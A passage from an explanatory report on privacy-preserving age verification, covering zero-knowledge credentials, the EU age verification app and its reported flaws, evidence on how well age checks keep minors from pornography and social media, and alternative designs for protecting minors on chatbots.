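where *Z*, *R* and *S* are public and all arithmetic is modulo a large public number. The phone can disguise the signature by picking a random *r* and replacing *A* with *A* × *S*ʳ and *v* with *v* − *e* × *r*. The equation still holds, because the changes cancel out. The phone shows each website a freshly disguised *A* and proves in zero knowledge that it knows the other numbers. The Dutch identity wallet Yivi uses credentials of this kind. Its makers say in Yivi's *If the European Age Verification app launches today, it will be broken* that people use them daily in healthcare, government and education.

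BBS, a later scheme named after Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, works similarly but uses elliptic curves, which makes the numbers smaller. A BBS proof for an ordinary credential is usually smaller than a kilobyte, and a phone can produce it in milliseconds. Proving that a hidden birth date falls before a cutoff takes extra work, so an issuer may instead sign a separate "over 18" field.

Both schemes are hard to adopt because governments would have to issue new credentials. Many digital identity documents carry signatures made with ECDSA, an older standard that the security chips in phones also use.

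Google's system, Longfellow, works with those existing documents. Its designers expressed the checks on an ECDSA-signed document as a circuit, a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, and the phone proves that it holds a document that passes every check. Frigo (2025), one of the designers, explains that the circuit checks two signatures. The issuer signs a hash of the document, and the phone's security chip signs a record of the current session. The second signature shows that the phone the document belongs to is taking part.

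Longfellow's proofs are bigger and slower than BBS proofs. Frigo and the cryptographer abhi shelat reported in their 2024 paper on the system that a phone needed about 1.2 seconds to make a full proof. The proofs are a few hundred kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph. Slides presented at the IETF, an internet standards body, call this "acceptable performance". Someone who proves her age to a chatbot once would hardly notice the delay.

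Complexity is a bigger concern than speed. If a mistake in the circuit let a false birth date through, operators would struggle to find the forgeries, because a forged proof would look like any other. This gives Google good reason to let outsiders inspect the code, which it released in July 2025. *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance* (Stapelberg, 2025) linked the release to Google's work on EU age checks with Sparkasse, a German banking group. Three outside groups reviewed the system in 2025, and later versions fixed the problems they found, according to the European Commission's *Threat Model*, a security analysis of the EU's age verification app. But Google regularly releases new circuits (*Longfellow ZK System spec parameters*), and each one could introduce a new mistake.

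### How the EU's app works

The Commission published a blueprint for the app in July 2025 and declared it "feature ready" in April 2026, according to the European Commission's *The EU approach to age verification*. Countries and companies can adapt it but may not change its privacy features. The app currently proves that a user is over 18, and its designers say it could also prove other ages, such as 13.

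The user deals with an issuer first and a website later:

1. **Enrolment.** The user installs the app, and an issuer checks their age. The European Commission's *Operational, Security, Product, and Architecture Specifications* allow national electronic ID, a passport or identity card, or the records of a bank or mobile network.
2. **Issue.** The issuer sends the app a batch of signed attestations that say only "over 18". The recommended batch is 30, each valid for up to three months.
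3. **Presentation.** A website asks for proof. The app shows which website is asking, and the user approves the request with a PIN, fingerprint or face. If the website is open on another device, the app normally uses Bluetooth to check that the phone is nearby.
4. **Verification.** The website checks the proof against a signed EU list of approved issuers. It does not contact the issuer.

The app can present an attestation by sending either a zero-knowledge proof made with Longfellow or the signed attestation itself, which it then deletes. The signed attestation is again a one-time token, so an issuer that secretly kept copies could match them with a website's records. The Commission rates this risk as low because it would take "active wrongdoing" by a regulated issuer. But its description of the threat also covers an issuer that is forced to cooperate, which could happen through a court order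 without any wrongdoing by the issuer.

### Does the EU app use zero-knowledge proofs yet?

In August 2026 the European Commission changed the specification to require the app to use a zero-knowledge proof wherever the phone supports it, with the plain attestation kept as a fallback, according to its *EU Age Verification Blueprint*. Websites must accept both methods, so people with older phones can still get in, but with weaker privacy.

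A requirement in the specification does not guarantee that the apps people use will meet it. Yivi found that only a demonstration version of the app could make zero-knowledge proofs, and that the official software for websites could not accept them. EFF also reported in August that the feature was switched off outside the demonstration version. Both findings may predate the revised specification, but they are hard to reconcile with the April announcement in which the European Commission (2026) called the app "completely anonymous". Even when everything works as intended, the fallback shows the website which issuer signed the attestation, which usually reveals the user's country.

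The app is not yet in general use. France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland are piloting it during 2026 before making it available, according to the Commission. The European Commission (2026) wants every EU country to offer it by the end of the year, either separately or inside a national digital identity wallet. Chatbot operators may have more reason to accept the app later. *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (Burt, 2026) reports that the proposed EU KIDS Act would extend age checks to AI services and rely on these wallets in the long term.

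### What flaws have researchers reported?

The most serious finding comes from Yivi, whose wallet competes with the EU's app. Yivi examined the app's public code and found that, during enrolment, the phone did the passport and face checks by itself and then sent the issuer a birth date, with no evidence that anybody had scanned a passport. A person who tampered with the process could therefore get a genuine attestation with a false age. Zero-knowledge proofs cannot fix this, because the issuer would really have signed the attestation.

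In its threat model, the Commission classes the phone-only passport check as a sample that does not reach the required level of assurance, and tells countries to replace it with national electronic ID or a check that involves a server. This makes enrolment more secure but less private. In Yivi's version, the issuer would receive the user's name, nationality, document number and birth date, but not the face image in the passport. Yivi recommends immediately deleting everything except the birth date.

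EFF also reported that a researcher had used a browser extension to get the same "over 18" token accepted repeatedly. The design should prevent this, because each request contains a new random number that the app must include in its reply, and the app deletes a plain attestation after using it once. The Commission rates the remaining risk of reuse as "none". If EFF's account is right, the software that the researcher tested did not follow the specification.

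For many of its other ratings, the Commission assumes each country will finish security work that the blueprint leaves to it, such as detecting modified phones and limiting how many batches one person can get. The Commission rates none of the 24 threats on its list above "medium", but a country that skips this work cannot rely on those ratings.

### The identity check remains

A user of the EU's app still has to prove their identity, or at least their age, to an issuer. Attestations expire, so anyone who keeps using the app must do this again at least every three months. Each check may be little more than a login for someone with electronic ID, but someone who enrols with a passport might have to scan it four times a year.

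A chatbot user may need only one age check if the operator records the result and no law requires the operator to repeat it.

Enrolment is also where a determined teenager would probably attack. Educated Guesswork explains that remote ID checks resist masks and fake cards moderately well but are much worse at stopping an attacker who controls the camera and can feed in any video. If the fraud succeeds, the attacker gets a valid credential, and every proof made from it is valid too.

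### Can an adult lend a credential?

An adult can approve a check for a minor, tell the minor the app's PIN, or enrol on the minor's phone. Enrolling on the phone helps the minor most, because the minor can then pass age checks for up to three months without further help. The Commission accepts this because the alternative, a face scan at every use, would be a disproportionate invasion of privacy. In browsers that support it, the Bluetooth check stops a stranger in another city from approving a request.

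The Commission also worries that businesses might pay adults to enrol other people's phones. It expects the limits on batches to make this unprofitable, since each enrolment covers one phone and someone must repeat it every three months. It also counts the 30 single-use attestations as a limit. But the single-use rule applies to plain attestations, so a phone that makes zero-knowledge proofs may be able to pass any number of checks in those three months.

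Strong privacy makes lending harder to detect. If one credential opens 500 chatbot accounts, the operator sees 500 unrelated proofs. As a partial solution, the phone can combine a secret in the credential with the website's name to produce a code, and prove in zero knowledge that it did so correctly. The code is always the same at one chatbot but unrelated to the codes that other services receive. The operator could then limit how many accounts each credential opens. But an adult who keeps two accounts separate for good reasons would reveal that they belong to the same person.

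### Who is left out when credentials depend on a phone?

A credential tied to a phone's security chip is hard to copy, but not every phone has a suitable chip. The EU's app uses the chip when there is one and also works on phones without one, because the Commission judged that excluding people with older phones would be worse than the risk of copying. People without a smartphone cannot use the app, even though countries may let them enrol in person.

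Checks on the phone's software can exclude more people. Apple and Google offer services that confirm an app is genuine and nobody has modified the phone. *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*, a post on the project's public discussion page, urged the developers to abandon a plan to use these services. Yivi points out that Google's service would shut out people who use GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android without Google's built-in services. Google would also learn when somebody used the age app. The threat model now lists these services as one example of acceptable protection, so the effect will depend on what each country chooses.

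### Cancelling a credential without tracking its owner

Adults do not become minors again, so an age credential needs cancelling only if someone has stolen it or obtained it by fraud. If the issuer numbered each credential and published a list of cancelled numbers, a website would need to see a user's number to check it, and that number would link the user's visits just as *c* did in the hash chain. If the website asked the issuer instead, the issuer would learn which website the user was visiting.

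A phone can avoid both problems by proving in zero knowledge that its number is not on the list, but this makes the proof more complicated and requires the phone to have an up-to-date list. The EU avoided the problem by making attestations short-lived and not requiring a way to cancel them individually.

That choice matters most if someone steals an issuer's signing key, because they could then create "over 18" attestations for anyone. Websites would reject these forgeries once the Commission removed the issuer from its list, but they would also reject the attestations of the issuer's honest users, who would have to enrol again. The Commission estimates that forgeries could circulate for three months in the worst case. It considers this acceptable for a yes-or-no statement about age and advises services with more at stake to add a cancellation list.

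### What can the operator still learn?

A zero-knowledge proof does not hide information that reaches the operator in other ways. The operator still receives the user's IP address and browser details, and it may have an email address, payment card details and months of conversations. Because the user logs in, the operator can recognise them at every visit, even if their proofs are unlinkable. If a subscriber's payment card already reveals their legal name, withholding the name from the proof does little for them.

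Several answers that are harmless on their own can also together reveal a user's exact birth date. If a wallet would prove any cutoff date an operator chose, each answer could halve the range of possible birth dates, and about 15 questions would identify one day out of 30,000. The EU's app prevents this because it can prove only that a user meets age limits the issuer has signed.

A chatbot operator could also accept a proof of age and still require a name. EFF warns in an article on digital ID that little restricts what a website can request where there is no comprehensive privacy law. The EU's age attestation contains no other personal data, so the Commission lets any website request one without registering. A full identity wallet holds much more, and EU law requires organisations that request data from those wallets to register and declare what they will ask for. Users elsewhere may have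 only a consent screen, which protects them poorly if refusing means losing the service.

### Does the store of identity data only move?

EFF argues that zero-knowledge proofs merely "push the burden of trust down the road", and that an issuer could track every use of a credential. AVPA, which represents age-checking companies, replies that a properly designed system keeps the issuer from learning where people present their proofs. AVPA's reply on tracking fits the EU's design better, because the website never contacts the issuer and a zero-knowledge proof leaves them no way to match their records. EFF's tracking concern would fit a system that made users fetch a new token from the issuer at each login.

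The complaint about storage applies only to some issuers. A bank or government agency that already knows the user's birth date doesn't need a new copy of their passport, so no store of scans moves to it. If the issuer is a vendor that scans passports and keeps them, the scans are stored with the issuer instead of the operator's vendor, and the collection could be much larger if the whole country uses the same issuer. A vendor that deletes the scans after issuing the attestations reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because an intruder could still copy new scans as they arrive.

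Even the worst of these stores would reveal less than the records of a vendor that checks ages for a particular chatbot. A thief would learn that someone had obtained proof of age, but not that they wanted to use a companion app. The thief would need evidence from another source to blackmail them over their conversations.

EFF's concern about power is harder to answer. *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification* (Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi), research from the browser company Brave, also warns that systems built on central authorities can exclude people and create new points of control. An issuer can refuse a woman new attestations without knowing where she uses them, and in the EU's system she needs new ones every three months. If several banks and mobile networks issue them, she can go to another issuer. If the state's electronic ID is the only option, a single refusal could shut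 her out of every service that accepts no other proof.

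## Do age checks keep minors out, and what are the alternatives?

An age check is worth having only if it protects children, however private it is. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether age checks on chatbots do. The best evidence comes from pornography sites and social networks, where checks deter some minors, miss others and lead some to services that don't check ages.

### Pornography sites in the UK

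Pornography sites in the UK began checking ages on a large scale in July 2025. According to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), 32 services of various kinds completed over 69 million checks between July and December, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites checked ages, including all of the top ten. Another ten blocked UK visitors, and the other 26 showed pornography without checking ages.

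UK visits to pornography sites had fallen by a third by December 2025, according to MLex's *UK visits to porn sites fall by a third* (2025). But that figure combines adults and children, so it doesn't show how many minors stayed away.

Ofcom tracked the devices of a panel of 8-to-14-year-olds between October 2025 and March 2026. In a month, 8% of them visited a pornography site. Half of this group went only to sites with age checks, and 87% of all visits lasted under 30 seconds, so many of these children probably saw an age check and left. The other half, 4% of the panel, also visited sites without checks and most likely saw pornography. Ofcom excluded one child from the totals because that child accounted for more than half of the time spent on these sites.

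Five children visited pornography sites both in this study and in an earlier one, conducted before the checks began. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy went from using only Pornhub to trying 25 sites. Five children are too few to give a rate, but their behaviour shows how a check can work on one site while a child still finds pornography on another.

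Search engines make it easy to find sites without age checks. In Ofcom's tests, a third of Google's first-page results for general pornography searches led to sites with neither an age check nor a block on UK visitors. Ofcom also examined traffic to 17 sites without checks and found that ten had gained visitors, including one that went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. It concludes that checks work on individual sites but not yet across the sector. Ofcom enforces the rules, so it has an interest in finding that they work, but its conclusion about the sector runs against that interest.

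### How many children get round the checks?

Daily users of VPN apps in the UK doubled to about 1.5 million after the checks began, then fell to 900,000 by November. It is unclear how many were children.

BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026) surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 for the UK government. It found that 26% had used a VPN, mostly for reasons such as privacy or watching foreign videos, and 7% had used one to reach age-restricted services. It was much more common to avoid age checks altogether, and 37% had chosen a website, app or game because it didn't have one.

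In the same survey, 39% said they had got round an age check. Most of these checks seem to have only asked users to state their age. The answers suggest that a stricter check would stop many of the children who now lie about their age, though children may exaggerate or hide what they have done. Some would still get help from adults. More than a fifth of the VPN users said a parent or guardian had helped them set up the VPN.

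### Social media in the UK and Australia

The results from social media are weaker. Ofcom found that 70% of 11-to-17-year-olds remembered seeing harmful content online in a four-week period before the UK's rules took effect, and 73% did a few months later. But the share who had seen something inappropriate that upset or scared them fell from 29% to 24%.

One reason is that, as Lueks and colleagues point out, a social network that wants to protect minors has to sort both users and content, then match content to users. Some networks may also have missed large numbers of children, according to Ofcom, which examined four that infer ages from behaviour. Ofcom has long had "serious doubts" about this method, which is also the first one ChatGPT uses.

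Child-safety groups see these results as a reason to enforce the rules better. Internet Matters told Ofcom it had found only modest reductions in most kinds of harmful content that children see. The UK Safer Internet Centre said such content persists on platforms with weak age verification and little moderation.

Platforms in Australia removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December 2025, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. They had blocked more than 300,000 other accounts by March, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*.

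But the law changed children's habits much less. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the law took effect and about three months later. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, and the share who used any of these platforms fell from 85.9% to 81.5%. Most children who had accounts kept them or opened new ones. Both sets of figures can be right, because one child may have several accounts, including some they no longer use.

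Few of these children needed a clever way around the age checks. Half of those who still had accounts said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said a platform had estimated their age wrongly. Some platforms also let children repeat the same check until they passed, according to eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*. The regulator is investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and the government said in June that it would double the maximum penalty, FBC News reported.

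The survey is therefore better evidence of poor implementation than of what a working check would achieve. The share of children who agreed that "most kids my age use social media" did fall from 85% to 74%, which may make it easier for some children to stay off it even if others get past the checks. However, the share of parents who didn't know their child had recently used social media rose from 23% to 33%.

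### A security test of 15 providers

Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026), in *X-rated Compliance Theater*, tested how well age checks on pornography sites resist deliberate cheating. They took the 100 most visited adult sites in each of Italy, Germany, France and the UK, then removed duplicates and sites such as dating services, which left 154. Of these, 69 checked the visitor's age when the connection came from the UK, 38 when it came from France, seven from Germany and four from Italy.

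The sites used 15 outside providers. Ten estimated age from a face, and all ten accepted a false image or video in at least one test. Some tests required only ordinary devices, while others took technical skill. Eight providers checked documents, and four accepted obvious fakes. Two providers also compared the document with a selfie, and both rejected the fakes, but this check collects the most sensitive data.

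These results are counts of providers, so they don't show how many minors the checks keep out. A provider that fails one demanding test may still stop most 13-year-olds, and Lavermicocca and colleagues accept that regulators may only want to reduce casual access. But they argue that requiring all adults to take age checks reduces their privacy, which may not be justified if the checks are easy to get round.

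The study also found that age checks can wrongly reject adults. Three providers offered to estimate age from an email address, but none of them accepted the researchers' own personal accounts. Such failures can make evasion more common, because adults who can't pass a check honestly have a reason to look for a way around it, as do adults who don't trust it with their data. Lueks and colleagues therefore judge an age check by its public acceptance as well as its effectiveness and side effects.

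### What carries over to chatbots?

A minor turned away by one chatbot can look for another, just as the 14-year-old boy looked for other pornography sites. Some companion apps are small and based abroad, where regulators have trouble collecting fines. Anyone can also download an open-weight AI model and run it on their own computer. When a teenager does this, there is no operator to check their age.

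Running a good model at home takes a suitable computer and some patience, so minors are much more likely to try another website. But a small company can put the same model into a simple app, which removes that obstacle.

An age check can still reduce harm if some minors leave for a worse service. Suppose it stops a share *b* of minors, a share *m* of those it stops move elsewhere, and the new service is *r* times as harmful. Compared with having no check, the remaining harm is:

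remaining harm = (1 − *b*) + *b* × *m* × *r*

If the check stops 80% of minors, 30% of those move to a new service, and that service is twice as harmful, total harm is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.3 × 2) = 0.68 of its level without the check, a fall of about a third. If the new service is four times as harmful, total harm rises to 1.16 times that level. However many minors get past it, the check reduces harm whenever *m* × *r* is less than one, where *m* is the share of stopped minors who move and *r* is the harm of the new service relative to the old one. Nobody has measured *m* or *r* for chatbots.

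The formula also leaves out what minors lose when a check keeps them from a useful service. Lueks and colleagues argue that any assessment has to include this loss, because restricting access can infringe children's rights to information, education and free expression.

Age checks may cause fewer minors to leave a chatbot than a pornography site, because a chatbot can offer them a restricted version and a teenager who moves to another chatbot loses their conversation history. But a teenager who is attached to a particular companion may also try harder to get past its age check.

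Knowing a user's age could also do more good on a chatbot than on a social network. A social network has to find harmful posts among those its users write, whereas a chatbot's operator trains and controls the system that writes the replies. The benefit depends on how well the chatbot's restricted version for minors works, and testers have already found failures in ChatGPT's.

The closest thing to a direct measurement is the *Wall Street Journal*'s report that ChatGPT's software misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. This error rate doesn't show whether the other 88% came to less harm. Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors would be a good subject for a study if researchers could find out where its young users went.

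### Protecting minors without checking everyone

*Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts the provisions in American chatbot bills into six groups. Only one covers establishing ages and restricting minors' access. The others include content safeguards, limits on data use, and disclosure. The table compares five alternatives to checking everyone's age.

| Measure | Who benefits | Main gap | Identity data needed |
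|---|---|---|---|
| Safe defaults for every user | All minors, and some adults | Adults lose features they may want | None |
| Checks only for high-risk features | Minors who would otherwise use those features | Harm in ordinary conversation | Proof of age from users who want the features |
| Parental controls | Children whose parents set them up | Children whose parents don't, or whose parents are the problem | Usually a link between two accounts; more if the parent must prove who they are |
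| Crisis protocols | Anyone who shows signs of danger | Slower harms, such as dependence | None, unless the operator alerts a parent |
| Independent audits of design | Everyone, if the operator fixes the faults | Faults that the auditor misses | None |

**Safe defaults.** California accepts safe defaults, which apply a child's restrictions to every user, in place of an age check. Adults are then restricted too, and if they can turn the restrictions off with one click, children can do the same.

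ITIF opposes several of the rules such defaults would include, such as limits on flattery and usage time. It cites a study in *Science* finding that people prefer flattering AI models even when the models give bad advice, and concludes that the law should leave the choice to users and parents. But the same finding also supports legal limits, because competition won't get rid of a chatbot that people like despite its bad advice.

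**Checks for high-risk features.** Some social networks already ask for proof of age only when a user wants adult content or features. Ofcom studied five of them and found that between 2% and 5% of their UK users completed a check each month. The companies said they chose this approach partly to collect less data.

It also avoids one of the broadest objections to mandates. EFF (2026) told a Senate committee that the SCREEN Act, another federal bill, would make nearly any service that hosts a single piece of sexually explicit content, including social networks such as Reddit, check every user's age.

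However, a chatbot has no separate adult section, so its software has to recognise when an ordinary conversation turns into role-play. ITIF asks whether a conversation about sexual orientation counts as sexual, or whether one about a war counts as violent. An operator that draws the line too cautiously would ask adults for identification when they ask about history.

ITIF wants phones and computers to offer a "child flag", an optional parental control that tells apps and websites the user is underage. A parent would set it once, and other adults would not have to do anything. The flag would protect only children whose parents turn it on, and Australia's survey shows that parents often don't know what their children use.

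Parents can also be the wrong people to decide. ITIF warns that giving parents chat logs could endanger children who use a chatbot to talk privately about subjects such as being gay or problems at home.

Mandatory parental consent also has critics. In EFF's *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) writes that many internet companies already bar children under 13 because the existing consent rules are so complicated. A wider consent rule might lead operators to exclude older children as well.

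The GUARD Act would ban minors from AI companions even if their parents approve. In *Congress Narrowed The GUARD Act, But Serious Problems Remain* (2026), a post republished by Techdirt, EFF accepts that the narrower version answers some of the broadest criticisms of the bill, but objects that parents who want their teenagers to use these systems would still face significant hurdles. Supporters can answer that a parent has no practical way to judge how a companion will behave after months of conversation.

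**Crisis protocols** have support from both sides, including ITIF, which lists eight states besides California with similar laws or bills. They protect adults as well as minors. California requires operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

That number is weak evidence of whether anyone was safer. The dispute over Adam Raine's death suggests that a useful protocol also has to change the rest of the conversation, for example by stopping the chatbot from discussing methods of suicide.

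**Audits.** An auditor can test a chatbot by posing as teenagers, as the psychiatrist Andrew Clark did, and repeat the test after every update. Users don't have to hand over identity documents. Utah has a similar rule for mental-health chatbots. Licensed therapists must help develop and review them, and the company must test that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a human. An audit only finds faults, so a regulator needs the power to make the operator fix them.

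### One service, three designs

Suppose a companion chatbot has one million users, of whom 900,000 are adults and 100,000 are minors. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- One adult in five and one minor in five want romantic role-play.
- Every adult who meets a check uploads one document and passes.
- One minor in ten gets past a check with somebody else's document, and the rest upload nothing.
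- The restrictions always work, and nobody leaves the service.

In the first design, users must pass an age check to get the adult version. In the second, the operator checks only users who want role-play, and the chatbot is otherwise the same for all ages. In the third, the operator checks nobody and gives everyone the protections meant for children.

| Design | Documents collected | Minors using role-play | Minors without the other protections | Adults restricted |
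|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for all | 910,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Check for role-play only | 182,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Safe defaults for all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900,000 |

Checking ages only for role-play keeps as many minors out of role-play as checking every user, while collecting a fifth as many identity documents. But it does nothing about other harms, such as a chatbot encouraging a lonely 14-year-old to avoid their friends.

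An operator could combine the second and third designs by giving everyone safe defaults and requiring a check only to unlock role-play. It would collect 182,000 documents, and 2,000 minors would still use role-play, though they would keep the other protections. The remaining restrictions would also apply to adults, so this option is much more practical if those restrictions are mild.

The assumption about demand roughly matches experience on the five social networks that check only for adult material, where the monthly shares of users who completed a check between July and November 2025 add up to about 16%. A face scan before the document check would also reduce the number of documents collected. If the scan refused 13.9% of adults, as one algorithm did in NIST's test with a challenge age of 25, checking all users would collect about 125,000 documents from adults, and checking for role-play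 would collect about 25,000. But the service would process face scans from everyone who took the check.

The third design looks best for minors partly because the example assumes that restrictions always work. If restrictions failed for 5% of the minors who had them, safe defaults would leave 5,000 minors unprotected. The check for all would leave 14,500 unprotected, counting the 10,000 who got past it and the 4,500 for whom the restrictions failed. However, an operator might weaken a default that annoys 900,000 adults. If the weaker default failed for 20% of minors, it would leave 20,000 unprotected, more than the check for all.

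The result also changes if minors can switch to another service. Either check blocks role-play for 18,000 minors who want it, and safe defaults block it for all 20,000. If three in ten of those minors found it elsewhere, that would be 5,400 under either check or 6,000 under safe defaults, far more than the 2,000 who got past the check. The operator might protect more minors by making the restricted version worth staying for than by making the check stricter.
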